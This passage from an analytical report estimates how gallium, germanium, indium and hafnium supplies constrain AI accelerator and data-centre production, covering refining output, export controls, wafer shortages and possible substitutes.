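Two sizeable gallium plants are being developed. In July 2026 Alcoa and its government backers committed to one at the Wagerup alumina refinery in Western Australia. It is expected to produce 100 tonnes a year, about a tenth of world demand, according to Export Finance Australia's *Albanese Government supports Wagerup critical mineral project* (2026). Construction began in August, according to Semiconductor Today's *Ground broken on Alcoa-Sojitz Gallium Recovery Project in Western Australia*. Metlen's 50-tonne plant in Greece should start production in 2027 and reach full output in 2028.

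Together, the two plants would supply 150 tonnes. Reported US consumption is 19 tonnes, and the gallium arsenide wafers that the US imports contain perhaps another 50. Metlen expects its 50 tonnes alone to cover present European demand. So they might meet most American and European needs, but not those of Japan, whose companies also make gallium arsenide wafers.

Other plans are less certain. The Payne Institute lists projects in Canada, Kazakhstan and India totaling 65 tonnes, and another 60 tonnes at Stade in Germany. The Stade plant closed in 2016, and the restart its owner announced in 2021 still hasn't happened.

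The main obstacle to these projects is economic rather than technical. According to Fastmarkets' *A make-or-break year for non-Chinese gallium market*, a new plant takes 12 to 18 months to bring online, but investors would want protection against a fall in the price. The IEA estimates that refining projects outside the dominant supplier country cost 20 to over 150 per cent more to build and, on average, about 50 per cent more to run.

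Metlen says it can produce gallium for less than $300 per kilogram, which would be profitable even at the 2025 import price. But Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026) points out that a surge of cheap Chinese exports could undercut new producers, and that European customers have hesitated to sign long contracts. An unnamed US technology company has already agreed to buy about a quarter of Metlen's planned output. Such a contract moves the price risk to the buyer, and a rich company that cares more about supply than price can easily bear it.

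### Which uses could do without it

Gallium is easiest to replace in power supplies. Manufacturers used silicon switches for decades and still sell them. Silicon carbide, with a band gap of about 3.3 electronvolts, is closer to gallium nitride and contains no scarce elements. It generally switches more slowly than gallium nitride, so the power supply would be somewhat larger. If returning to plain silicon cut a power supply's efficiency from 98 to 96 per cent, the data centre would draw about 2 per cent more electricity for the same work, and the supply would give off twice as much heat. An operator with a fixed amount of electricity would lose about 2 per cent of its compute.

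Gallium is harder to replace in lasers, because silicon emits light poorly. Schnebele lists indium phosphide as a substitute in some infrared lasers, but using it shifts demand to indium, another by-product metal under Chinese export licensing. Copper cables can replace optical links over a few metres, which covers connections within a rack but not across a building.

Schnebele reports two substitutes for gallium arsenide in radio chips: silicon competes with it in the amplifiers of mid-range 3G phones, and silicon-germanium is replacing it in some fast transistors. These substitutions matter little to AI hardware, but they free gallium for other buyers.

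Schnebele sees no effective substitute for gallium in many defence uses. Semiconductor Today's *US Department of War investing $174m in Alcoa’s alumina refinery* lists advanced radar, missile defence, military communications and infrared sensors. Older radars worked with vacuum tubes and silicon transistors, so Schnebele presumably means that the replacements would be bulkier or have a shorter range. The danger for AI companies is indirect, because in a severe shortage governments would probably supply radar makers first.

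### How long the limit would hold

A well-funded AI developer could get through a gallium embargo mostly by preparing for it. Ten million accelerators, at half a gram each, need five tonnes of gallium, which would cost about $17 million at the October 2026 price. The purchase would still strain the market, because US consumers held only 3.4 tonnes in stock at the end of 2025.

A stockpile of gallium is useful only if someone outside China can turn it into components. The Payne Institute found only one gallium arsenide wafer maker with headquarters in the US, AXT, and it does all its manufacturing in China, although Japanese and German companies make such wafers elsewhere. The IEA warns that only one or two specialised suppliers provide the equipment for ultra-high-purity refining and compound semiconductor manufacturing. Compound Semiconductor estimates that chipmakers need 12 to 24 months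 to approve a second supplier. Building a gallium plant and then getting it approved would therefore take two to three and a half years, or less if the buyer starts testing samples during construction. Meanwhile, the developer could use silicon power supplies, which would reduce its compute by a few per cent.

Over a longer period, the limit depends on how much gallium factories waste. If every refinery extracted gallium at the Payne Institute's rates, they would produce 4,700 tonnes a year, enough for about 9 billion accelerators at half a gram each. That is fewer than the 14 billion A100s that could be made with a year's tin output, so gallium would run out before tin or copper. But the half-gram figure is based on factories wasting 99 per cent of the gallium they buy. If they wasted 90 per cent, the same gallium would be enough for more than 90 billion accelerators, and tin and copper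 would run out first.

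## Germanium and indium: light between chips

The gallium arsenide lasers in a data centre reach only about 100 metres. Longer links use indium phosphide lasers, which send infrared light through glass fibres that contain germanium. Like gallium, both metals are by-products, and exporting them from China requires a licence. Some buyers struggled to get them in 2026. The most serious shortage that year was of indium phosphide wafers, the thin crystal discs on which manufacturers build lasers, even though there was plenty of indium to make them.

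### Why clusters send data as light

Thousands of accelerators share the work of training a large model, and they have to exchange results many times a second. Copper cables carry that traffic well over short distances, but the signal fades over longer ones because a rapidly alternating current flows mostly near the surface of the wire, which raises the resistance. At 50 gigahertz, roughly the frequency in a lane (a single signal path) carrying 200 gigabits per second, the current runs in a layer about 0.3 micrometres thick. A plain copper cable reaches two or three metres at 100 gigabits per second per lane and about one metre at 200. Light of the right wavelength loses only about 8 per cent of its power in a kilometre of fibre, whatever the data rate.

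Analysts at the research firm Yole expect light to replace copper first between racks, then inside them, and finally beside the processor. According to Compound Semiconductor's *AI optics*, they forecast that sales of optical chips for AI will grow from $2.3 billion in 2025 to $43.5 billion in 2031, almost all of it from indium phosphide.

### One link from end to end

A link between two racks might carry 800 gigabits per second each way, in eight lanes of 100. A small module at each end, called a transceiver, turns electrical signals into light and back.

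The light starts in an indium phosphide laser, where electrons drop across the band gap and release energy as photons, the particles of light. A photon carries almost no momentum, so an electron can easily emit one only if the state it drops into has nearly the same momentum as the state it leaves. Indium phosphide meets this condition, so its band gap is called direct. Silicon has an indirect band gap, meaning that electrons at the bottom of the upper band have a different momentum from the empty states below. They can emit a photon only if a crystal vibration takes up the difference at the same moment, which happens so rarely that they nearly always lose their energy as heat first.

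Silicon can guide and modulate light, and some transceivers split one steady laser beam among several silicon modulators that encode the data. But every such "silicon photonics" product on the market still needs an indium phosphide laser, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*.

Most of the indium in that laser emits no light. Indium phosphide has a band gap of 1.34 electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of about 925 nanometres, while long links use 1,310 or 1,550 nanometres because glass is clearer there. Manufacturers therefore grow thin light-emitting layers of a related alloy with a smaller band gap on the wafer. The wafer mainly provides a crystal whose atoms have the right spacing for those layers to grow without defects.

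The light then enters a fibre as thick as a hair, with a core about 8 micrometres across. Germanium replaces about one in 28 of the core's silicon atoms, which raises the refractive index, the factor by which glass slows light, from about 1.444 to 1.449. That difference is enough to trap the light, because a ray that meets the edge of the core at a shallow angle reflects back in.

At the far end, a detector has to absorb the light and turn it into current. Silicon can't do this well, because a photon at 1,310 nanometres carries 0.95 electronvolts, less than silicon's band gap of 1.1, and passes through. Germanium and indium gallium arsenide both have smaller gaps. Germanium's gap is indirect, like silicon's, so it makes a poor laser, but it makes a good detector because a 0.95-electronvolt photon has enough energy to lift an electron in germanium without a change of momentum. Chipmakers can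 also grow germanium directly on a silicon chip.

### Where the metals come from

Germanium and indium come mainly from zinc ore. The zinc mineral sphalerite contains traces of both, which collect in the residues when a smelter extracts the zinc. Some lignite is rich in germanium. Burning it vaporises the germanium, which condenses on the fine ash. Refiners treat the ash or residue with hydrochloric acid and distil off germanium tetrachloride, the compound that fibre makers buy.

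Most of the production figures and prices below come from USGS. The crustal abundances are textbook values, and those for indium vary widely.

| | Germanium | Indium |
|---|---|---|
| Crustal abundance | about 1.4 ppm | 0.05 to 0.25 ppm |
| Sources | zinc ores, coal ash | zinc ores |
| Refinery output, 2025 | no reliable total; perhaps 140 tonnes | 1,100 tonnes |
| Main competing uses | infrared lenses, satellite solar cells | display coatings, solder |
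| Price per kilogram, 2025 | $3,150 in January, $5,380 in October | about $380 |

Indium is about as rare in the crust as silver. It is rarer than gallium, germanium, hafnium, copper or tungsten, but more common than gold or palladium. Yet refineries produce several times as much indium as germanium. The amount of germanium produced is a guess based on estimates from the early 2020s, because most producers publish no production data.

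China's exports of germanium metal, which are better documented, fell from 36.7 tonnes in the first nine months of 2023 to 18.8 in the same period of 2024 and 7.5 in that of 2025. China also refines about 70 per cent of the world's indium, and its exports of the unwrought metal were 72 per cent lower in September 2025 than a year earlier. Refineries elsewhere, mostly in South Korea, Japan and Canada, still produced 340 tonnes a year.

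The competing uses of germanium and indium take far more metal per item than optical links do. Germanium is transparent to the infrared that warm objects give off, so it makes good lenses for thermal cameras. A lens 5 centimetres across and 5 millimetres thick weighs about 50 grams. Indium tin oxide conducts electricity and lets visible light through, so it is useful for coating displays. A layer 150 nanometres thick contains about 0.8 grams of indium per square metre.

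### Delayed deliveries in Taiwan

With so few exporters, a government can restrict the supply of germanium without announcing a ban. In August 2026 Nikkei Asia reported that germanium- and quartz-based materials bound for Taiwan were being delayed at Chinese customs. According to the summary of that report in the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update* (2026), officials had questioned Chinese suppliers about their customers and shipments, and makers of chip equipment waited months and lost some revenue because of the delays. Tom's Hardware's *China strategically slows exports of critical materials* adds that some Taiwanese manufacturers lost orders while they waited. The delays began in 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *China reportedly delays germanium, quartz clearances, impacting Taiwan optics and aerospace suppliers*.

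The complaints are about late deliveries and lost sales, and include no figure for lost production. They come largely from one news story with mostly anonymous sources. The executive who told Nikkei that Taiwan had no alternative supplier was talking about quartz. The Institute for the Study of War forecasts that germanium delays will do more damage than quartz delays, because China supplies about 60 per cent of the world's germanium.

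Tom's Hardware reads the delays as selective because the affected companies work in optics, chip equipment and aerospace. That is plausible, since a Chinese exporter has to name the final user and officials can hold back one buyer's shipment while clearing another's. But all of Nikkei's sources were in Taiwan, so its story doesn't show that buyers elsewhere had an easier time. Buyers in Japan didn't, since China exported no germanium there in January and February 2026, compared with 400 kilograms in the same months of 2025, according to the South China Morning Post.

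American and British chipmakers seem to have been better off. Pao (2026) reported in *US, Japan race to secure chip-grade minerals as China curbs exports* that they could still get enough critical minerals, but with more paperwork and at higher prices.

### Milligrams per link

The core of a kilometre of standard fibre contains about 0.12 grams of glass, of which roughly 4 per cent, or 5 milligrams, is germanium. The 800-gigabit link needs 16 fibres, one for each lane in each direction. If the racks are 100 metres apart, the link uses 1.6 kilometres of fibre and 8 milligrams of germanium.

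TrendForce's *AI Boom Sparks Laser Crunch as Nvidia Tightens Grip on Supply Chain* (2025) forecast shipments of nearly 63 million transceivers of 800 gigabits or more in 2026, enough for about 31 million links. If each link were 100 metres long, the fibres would contain about 250 kilograms of germanium in total. Fibre makers lose much of the germanium they buy during deposition, but even if they lost 90 per cent, they would need only 2.5 tonnes, about 2 per cent of world output. Japan received 400 kilograms of germanium in early 2025, as much as 80 million kilometres of finished fibre contains. Detectors add a negligible amount, typically about half a nanogram each.

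A laser chip might be 0.5 millimetres long, 0.25 millimetres wide and 0.1 millimetres thick. High-power lasers can be several times larger. Indium phosphide is 4.8 times as dense as water and 79 per cent indium by mass, so a chip of this size contains about 50 micrograms of indium. A billion such chips contain 50 kilograms, or less than 0.005 per cent of indium output in 2025. A square metre of display coating contains as much indium as 16,000 of these chips.

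Manufacturing uses much more indium than the finished lasers contain. The crystal grower discards the ends of each crystal, and sawing the rest into wafers turns some of it to dust. The laser maker then grinds away most of each wafer's thickness and cuts out the chips, many of which fail their tests. If 99 per cent of the indium were lost, a billion lasers would need 5 tonnes, less than half a per cent of a year's output. The 2026 transceiver shipments would need 250 to 500 million lasers, at four to eight per transceiver.

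The result is similar for ordinary rock. One A100 uses the copper in about 23 tonnes of average rock, which also contains at least 1.1 grams of indium. That is enough indium for about 23,000 lasers if none were wasted, or 230 if 99 per cent were. An accelerator with a few dozen lasers would exhaust the rock's copper before its indium, even though indium is at least 200 times as rare.

### Enough indium, too few wafers

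Data-centre lasers were scarce in 2026. Lumentum, one of the two largest makers, was shipping over 30 per cent less than its customers wanted. Its chief executive expected a worse shortage than the one in memory chips, though Tom's Hardware notes that the company's valuation depends on the shortage lasting. Nvidia invested $2 billion in Lumentum and another $2 billion in its rival Coherent.

Indium phosphide crystals are hard to grow. The compound melts at about 1,060°C, and growers must keep the melt under about 27 atmospheres of pressure to stop phosphorus from escaping. The crystals are brittle and prone to dislocations. Dislocations, places where the rows of atoms don't line up, can ruin a laser. Few companies have mastered growing the crystals, and AXT and Sumitomo Electric make almost 80 per cent of the world's wafers. JX Advanced Metals makes about another 10 per cent, according to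 Reuters' *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* (2026). AXT makes most of its wafers in China, where it has needed a permit to export them since February 2025. In May 2026 it described the permits as its biggest challenge.

China allowed some InP wafer exports, and Liu (2026) reported in *China eases InP substrate exports, lifting compound semiconductor supply* that the first batch of the year shipped at the end of May. A week later, industry sources called the relief limited (Han, 2026, *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply*). Suppliers still described a severe shortage in late August (Liu, 2026, *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand*).

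A wafer supplier in Japan closed for nearly three weeks around the Golden Week holiday, for reasons unrelated to the supply of indium. IntelliEPI, which grows the thin layers on such wafers, blamed the closure for weak revenue in the second quarter. The company saw strong demand and named wafer supply as its main constraint, according to Liu's *IntelliEPI says Japan substrate outage hit 2Q26 revenue* (2026).

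Prices support the same conclusion. A 6-inch wafer contains roughly 45 grams of indium, worth about $17 at the 2025 price. Reuters reports that the wafer sells for $5,000, up 250 per cent since the controls began, while Yole puts it at about $4,000, up 70 per cent since 2024. The estimates differ mostly in the starting price, but in both the indium is worth less than half a per cent of the wafer's price. By one USGS estimate, the US indium price rose only 11 per cent in 2025. Refineries also had about 600 tonnes of unused capacity, though there may not be enough suitable residue to use all of it.

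Compound Semiconductor reports that nominal wafer capacity is about twice demand, but defective wafers, permit delays and long-term contracts leave too few for sale. One such contract reserves AXT wafers for Lumentum until the end of 2031, with a first deposit of $43.5 million and a second of the same size due later, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT announces long-term InP supply agreement with Lumentum*. A rich AI company can secure its own supply this way, but another buyer goes without unless the money pays for new crystal furnaces.

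Manufacturers are expanding quickly. AXT plans to double its capacity in 2026 and again in 2027, Sumitomo aims to triple its output by fiscal 2028, and JX wants to grow seven- to tenfold. Larger wafers also help. Coherent says that switching from 3-inch to 6-inch wafers more than quadruples a line's output of devices and cuts the cost of each one by more than half. The research firm LightCounting's April forecast that the transceiver shortage would end by the close of 2026 now looks too optimistic. In October, Yole forecast that the wafer gap would take two to three years to close, and on 26 November *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) still described indium phosphide as tightly constrained.

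If wafer production grew many times over, indium supply would start to matter. One new Chinese plant is meant to produce 40 tonnes of indium phosphide crystal a year, containing about 31 tonnes of indium, or nearly 3 per cent of world output. Ten plants of that size would need more than a quarter of world output. Manufacturers would then have good reason to recycle their sawdust and grindings, and display makers could replace indium tin oxide with substitutes such as zinc oxide, silver nanowires and carbon nanotubes.

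### Fibres and lasers made another way

Germanium is easier to replace than indium. A fibre needs only a difference in refractive index between its core and the surrounding glass, so a manufacturer can leave the core as pure silica and add fluorine to the surrounding glass to lower its index. Cable makers already use such fibres on some long undersea routes because pure silica scatters slightly less light. These fibres cost more to make but need no germanium. Phosphorus and aluminium can also replace germanium in raising the core's index, but they have other drawbacks. Detectors can use indium gallium arsenide instead of germanium, which requires a little more indium.

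Reuters's description of indium phosphide as a material with no substitute is roughly true today for links of more than 100 metres. On shorter links, gallium arsenide lasers at 850 nanometres already compete with it. Switching to them saves indium but uses gallium and more germanium, because these lasers usually feed a fibre with a core 50 micrometres wide, which has about 37 times the area of a standard core and somewhat more germanium in the glass. A kilometre of this fibre contains roughly 0.25 grams of germanium, compared with 5 milligrams in standard fibre.

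If all 31 million links from the earlier estimate used gallium arsenide lasers and wide-core fibre, they would save about 25 kilograms of indium in finished lasers, but the fibre would contain an extra 12 tonnes of germanium, almost a tenth of world output. The switch might still be sensible during a shortage of indium phosphide wafers, but it would make no sense during a shortage of germanium.

Laser makers can also get more out of each wafer. Nvidia says its switches with built-in optics use a quarter as many lasers as equivalent switches with plug-in transceivers, partly because one strong laser feeds several channels. Another approach is to bond thin pieces of indium phosphide to silicon, so that less of the expensive crystal serves only as support. Both methods use less indium phosphide but still need some. Researchers have also made 1,310-nanometre lasers by growing tiny dots of indium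 arsenide on gallium arsenide wafers. These lasers need almost no indium, but few manufacturers yet produce them in quantity.

### Trading copper for light

Copper cables need neither indium nor germanium. The table compares the metal in the cables, fibres and lasers of an 800-gigabit link. It excludes manufacturing waste and the copper in transceivers and circuit boards.

| Link | Copper | Indium | Germanium |
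|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres, copper cable | 70 g | none | none |
| 100 metres, indium phosphide lasers | none | 0.8 mg | 8 mg |
| 100 metres, gallium arsenide lasers | none | almost none | 400 mg |
| 100 metres, bundle of office network cables | 150 kg | none | none |

The first row assumes 16 pairs of wires, each wire 0.4 millimetres thick. At eight lasers per transceiver, a billion lasers could replace about 62 million such cables and save around 4,500 tonnes of copper, or 0.02 per cent of a year's mine output. The lasers would use less than 0.005 per cent of a year's indium if none were wasted, but nearly half a per cent if 99 per cent were wasted. Replacing copper links inside racks with optical ones could therefore use a larger share of the year's indium than the share of copper it saves, or a smaller one, depending mainly on how much indium factories waste.

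Going back to copper over long distances would be far worse. Good office network cable carries 10 gigabits per second for 100 metres, so one 800-gigabit link would need 80 cables, which together contain more copper than a hundred A100s. Replacing all 31 million optical links this way would take about 4.7 million tonnes of copper, a fifth of what the world's mines produce in a year. The electronics at the cable ends would also draw several hundred watts per link, against about 30 for a pair of optical transceivers. The copper estimate is too high because many real links are shorter than 100 metres, but small amounts of indium and germanium clearly replace a very large amount of copper.

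Builders use both copper cables and optical links, and Nvidia's plans combine the two, as Liu reported from its 2026 developer conference. When wafers are scarce, a designer can pack more accelerators into each rack, so that copper cables can connect more of them, and use lasers only between racks. The denser rack runs hotter and is harder to cool, so its cooling plates may need still more copper.

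## Hafnium: a rare element used in milligrams

Gallium, germanium and indium are mostly used in the equipment around a processor, but hafnium is in the processor itself, as an insulating film in nearly every transistor of an advanced chip. The film is so thin that a chemical analysis of a whole accelerator can easily miss it. Textbooks estimate that hafnium makes up 3 to 5 parts per million of the earth's crust, a little more than tin. But refineries produced only about 138 tonnes of it in 2024, according to Argus' *Semiconductors alter minor metal demand/supply balances* (2025), less than a thousandth of the world's tin output.

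### Why silicon dioxide stopped working

A transistor in a processor is a switch that controls whether current flows through a short strip of silicon called the channel. An insulator separates the channel from an electrode just above it called the gate. In the most familiar type, a positive voltage on the gate pulls electrons into the channel and turns the switch on. If the gate can pull in more charge at a given voltage, the transistor carries more current when on and shuts off more completely. That charge is proportional to the insulator's dielectric constant, which measures how strongly a material responds to an electric field, and inversely proportional to the insulator's thickness.

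For almost 40 years chipmakers insulated gates with silicon dioxide and improved them by making the layer thinner. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007) describes how this ended at Intel. The layer had shrunk from about 100 nanometres to 1.2, or five atoms, by 2003, and Intel made it no thinner in the next generation of chips. An electron behaves partly like a wave, and the wave is wider than a layer of five atoms, so some electrons cross the layer without the energy to get over the barrier it forms. Physicists call this tunnelling.

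Tunnelling increases roughly tenfold each time the layer gets 0.2 nanometres thinner. Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008) puts the leakage near 100 amperes per square centimetre at a thickness of one nanometre. A chip with a tenth of a square centimetre of such gates, running at one volt, would waste about 10 watts even when its transistors weren't switching.

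### A thicker film that acts thinner

A material with a higher dielectric constant can pull in the same charge with a thicker layer, which fewer electrons tunnel through. Engineers compare such materials by the thickness of silicon dioxide that would have the same electrical effect:

equivalent thickness = actual thickness × 3.9 ÷ the new material's dielectric constant

Silicon dioxide has a dielectric constant of 3.9 and hafnium oxide has one of about 20, so a 2-nanometre film of hafnium oxide has the same capacitance as 2 × 3.9 ÷ 20 = 0.39 nanometres of silicon dioxide. Matching the old 1.2-nanometre silicon dioxide layer would take 6.2 nanometres of hafnium oxide. Real gates usually keep about half a nanometre of silicon dioxide under the hafnium oxide because it forms a cleaner boundary with the channel, which brings the total equivalent thickness to about 0.9 nanometres. Hafnium oxide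 has a lower energy barrier than silicon dioxide, so it blocks fewer electrons per nanometre, but the extra thickness more than makes up for that.

Intel took about a decade to get such a film to work. Its engineers tested oxides of aluminium, titanium, tantalum, zirconium, lanthanum and hafnium, and for two years every one of them performed badly. The usual ways of depositing a film left it uneven, so charges got stuck in tiny gaps. The engineers then tried atomic layer deposition, in which a gas reacts with the surface only until it has covered every exposed spot. The operator pumps out the leftover gas, lets in a second one that reacts with the first layer, and repeats the cycle until the film is thick enough. Hafnium and zirconium films made this way were stable.

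The transistors were still slow because vibrations in the new insulator knocked electrons in the channel off course, and hard to turn on because the silicon gate bonded poorly to the film. Replacing the silicon gate with metal solved both problems, since a metal holds hundreds of times as many free electrons and screens out the vibrations. Intel had working research transistors in 2003 and began selling processors with the new gates in November 2007, as Intel's *Sixteen Eco-Friendly, Faster and 'Cooler' Chips* (2007) announced. Intel put the added cost at about 3 per cent per wafer.

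### What chipmakers could use instead

The table gives round textbook values for the main candidates. Measured constants vary with how a film is made.

| Insulator | Dielectric constant | A 2 nm film acts like | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon dioxide | 3.9 | 2.0 nm | leaks badly if made much thinner |
| Aluminium oxide | 9 | 0.87 nm | much smaller gain |
| Hafnium oxide | 20 | 0.39 nm | needs a metal gate to work well |
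| Zirconium oxide | 20 | 0.39 nm | reacts with silicon gates |
| Lanthanum oxide | 27 | 0.29 nm | absorbs moisture, reacts with the channel |

Zirconium oxide is the best substitute. Its main drawback was serious when gates were silicon, but advanced chips now have metal gates. Semiconductor Digest reports that the chipmaker Freescale mixed zirconium into its hafnium films because this made them more reliable. Memory makers already use zirconium oxide in the capacitors that store data. Zirconium is also more than 30 times as common in the crust as hafnium.

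Switching from hafnium to zirconium would take time, because a factory would have to retune its process and test the new transistors under simulated years of wear. Intel needed about four years to get from working transistors to products, but a factory making this switch could keep its deposition machines and probably most of its gate metals. The new transistors might also perform somewhat worse, because zirconium oxide turns crystalline at lower temperatures than hafnium oxide, and current can leak along the boundaries between crystals.

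Aluminium oxide would reduce performance more. To match 2 nanometres of hafnium oxide, an aluminium oxide film could be only 0.9 nanometres thick. Lanthanum oxide is better in theory but hard to handle, so chipmakers have mostly added small amounts of lanthanum to hafnium films instead.

Doing without any of these materials would be far worse. Intel (2007) reported that its new gates leaked less than a tenth as much as the old ones and let transistors carry over 20 per cent more current. The loss would be larger today because chipmakers have shrunk transistors many times since. Intel's last processors without hafnium had about 2 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, the A100's 54 billion transistors would cover about 27,000 square millimetres, which is more than a third of a 300-millimetre wafer and 32 times the area of the actual chip.

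That comparison is too pessimistic, because engineers would have found other ways to shrink transistors. In 2011 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC sold a 28-nanometre process that used silicon dioxide with added nitrogen and no hafnium. It was meant for phones, where low leakage matters more than speed. An A100 built that way might need about seven times the silicon area, and would run more slowly and use more electricity. That would be a severe loss for an AI company, so an insulator that performs like the hafnium one is indispensable, though it need not contain hafnium.

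### Weighing the film

A 2-nanometre film of hafnium oxide covering a 300-millimetre wafer contains about 1.2 milligrams of hafnium. The wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres, so the film has a volume of 0.00014 cubic centimetres. Hafnium oxide is 9.7 times as dense as water, so the film weighs about 1.4 milligrams, 85 per cent of which is hafnium. A kilogram of hafnium could therefore coat more than 800,000 wafers if none were wasted.

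Real factories use much more, for three reasons. First, the film covers more surface than it would on a flat channel. Many modern channels are thin fins with the gate on three sides, and the newest are stacked sheets with the gate all the way round. Fins 50 nanometres tall and 30 nanometres apart have over four times the surface of flat silicon, and the film also coats the walls of the trenches in which the gates form. Second, a factory may deposit the film several times, stripping it from some areas between rounds, to make transistors that switch on at different voltages. Third, much of the gas used in atomic layer deposition misses the wafer or leaves the chamber unreacted. The figures below are deliberately high guesses.

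| Assumption, each added to the last | Hafnium per wafer | Wafers per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| One flat film, no waste | 1.2 mg | 860,000 |
| Five times the surface | 5.8 mg | 170,000 |
| Three layers | 17 mg | 57,000 |
| 90 per cent lost in deposition | 170 mg | 5,700 |

If a wafer yields 30 working processors the size of an A100, making each one takes about 6 milligrams of hafnium, nearly all of which the factory wastes.

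Memory chips could need far more hafnium. They store each bit as charge in a capacitor shaped like a tall, narrow cylinder, and the walls of these cylinders might have 50 times the area of the wafer. A 5-nanometre film of hafnium oxide on them would contain about 145 milligrams of hafnium per wafer, and making it would take about 1.5 grams if 90 per cent of the hafnium were lost. A recent accelerator with eight stacks of twelve memory chips uses about a quarter of a wafer, counting rejects, so it would need almost 0.4 grams. That estimate is high because most of the film in these capacitors is zirconium oxide.

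Market figures suggest that the high estimates are closer to the truth than the estimate for a flat film. Andrew Matheson, president of the metal producer Nanoscale Powders, estimated that chipmakers used 40 tonnes of hafnium in 2024, according to Argus. That would be enough for one flat film on more than 30 billion wafers, but the world's factories process only about 100 million 300-millimetre wafers a year. If each of those wafers used 170 milligrams, they would need 17 tonnes, and many have no hafnium gates. Memory capacitors could plausibly account for much of the remainder, and some hafnium goes into filaments and electrodes. Factories may also waste more than 90 per cent of their hafnium.

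### Hafnium from reactor fuel

Matheson estimates that hafnium's other main use, in nickel alloys for the hot parts of jet engines and gas turbines, took 45 tonnes in 2024. Nuclear control rods and similar uses take less, and he expects them to reach 18 tonnes a year by 2030. Rhodium Group's *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Could Threaten the US Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2026) likewise lists hafnium among the minerals that new reactors need only in small amounts.

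Nuclear reactors affect the supply of hafnium much more than the demand for it. Nobody mines hafnium for its own sake. It occurs in zircon, the main ore of zirconium, because its atoms behave almost exactly like zirconium atoms and replace some of them in the crystal. For most purposes refiners leave it there, since it does no harm in ceramic glazes or foundry moulds. But they have to remove it from zirconium meant for reactor fuel tubes, which must let through the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Hafnium absorbs neutrons about 600 times as readily as zirconium, which is why it is used in control rods. Zirconium with its natural 2 per cent of hafnium absorbs about seven times as many neutrons as pure zirconium.

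Producers of nuclear-grade zirconium therefore have to remove the hafnium. They react the ore with chlorine and then separate the two metals in many stages, because each stage exploits only a slight difference between them. According to the US Bureau of Mines, the ore contains about 50 parts zirconium to one part hafnium, so producing a tonne of purified zirconium leaves about 20 kilograms of hafnium. In the late 1990s, this process yielded more hafnium than buyers wanted, and producers stockpiled the surplus.

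Zirconium ore contains far more hafnium than refiners extract. Mertie (1958) estimated in *Zirconium and hafnium in the southeastern Atlantic States* that 10 million tons of recoverable zircon contained 112,000 tons of hafnium, or about 1.1 per cent. Johnston (2026) puts world output of zirconium ores in 2025 at 1.0 to 1.2 million tonnes in *Zirconium and Hafnium*. If Mertie's share is typical, those ores contained 11,000 to 13,000 tonnes of hafnium, and refiners extracted about 1 per cent of it.

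### A small market under strain

Hafnium cost $781 per kilogram in 2021 and $3,800 in 2025, by Johnston's figures. On 12 May 2026 Argus (2026) assessed it at $13,500 to $14,000 in Rotterdam. SMM's *From Stability to Surge* (2026) attributes the rise to demand for AI chips and China's export controls. The controls haven't stopped trade completely. One trader quoted in Argus' *Hafnium approaches two-year high on fresh demand* (2025) had been unable to get a licence since October 2024, but another received one in August 2025. The same article reports 12 tonnes of unmet demand in a pure-metal market of only 70 to 75 tonnes a year.

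Part of the AI industry's demand for hafnium comes from its power plants. Data-centre developers have ordered many gas turbines, and some turbine blades contain hafnium. A 5-kilogram blade cast from an alloy with 1.5 per cent hafnium contains 75 grams, as much as nearly 200 accelerators would need even at 0.4 grams each.

Chipmakers can outbid almost everyone else. At $14,000 per kilogram, 0.4 grams costs less than $6, while the hafnium in the turbine blade costs about $1,000. Producers have already shifted supply toward the buyers who pay more. In 2022 Chinese refiners kept more of their hafnium in the form that electronics companies buy instead of converting it for aerospace, according to Argus' *Hafnium prices surge as supply concerns build*. Johnston notes that some other users can switch materials, to zirconium in certain alloys and to boron or a silver-indium-cadmium alloy in control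 rods. But the trade association MMTA warns that buyers generally use hafnium only where it is hard to replace, so a higher price does little to reduce demand in the short run.

The same price gives refiners a strong reason to separate more hafnium. At $14,000 per kilogram, the 20 kilograms that come with a tonne of zirconium are worth $280,000, over ten times the 2025 price of a tonne of ordinary zirconium metal. Gallium is worth far less than the alumina it comes with. Refiners could therefore profit from separating hafnium even if no reactor needed the zirconium, though the price would fall as they separated more.

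Several expansions were under way or possible before the latest price rise. Argus' *Hafnium supply must expand to meet demand* (2025) reports that output at the main French plant was expected to rise from 30 to 45 tonnes a year in 2026, that two American plants could add about 50 tonnes under existing permits, and that a Chinese processor was aiming for 140 tonnes, with no starting date. Together these expansions would more than double world output, but permits, waste disposal and a shortage of skilled workers could delay them.

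Four million accelerators, roughly what Nvidia sold in 2025, would need 1.6 tonnes of hafnium at 0.4 grams each, or about 1 per cent of world output. If every other buyer gave up its share, the 138 tonnes available would be enough for about 345 million accelerators. A year's palladium could supply 950 million A100s, so hafnium could run out first if the industry grew much larger. But if memory makers used only zirconium oxide in their capacitors, each accelerator would need about 6 milligrams of hafnium, and 138 tonnes would be enough for 23 billion. Separating all the hafnium in the zircon already mined would allow about 30 billion accelerators even at 0.4 grams each. Either change would make tin a tighter limit than hafnium, at 14 billion accelerators. An accelerator contains thousands of times as much tin as there is hafnium in its processor's gates.

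## Copper: the metal used by the tonne

A processor needs only milligrams of hafnium, but an AI data centre needs nearly 40 kilograms of copper for each accelerator. Inside each chip, copper wires, the narrowest of them 20 nanometres wide or less, link the transistors. Heatsinks and cold plates made of copper carry heat away from the chips. Copper cables and thick bars called busbars distribute power through the building, and the grid outside uses copper to deliver that power.

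### Where the mass is

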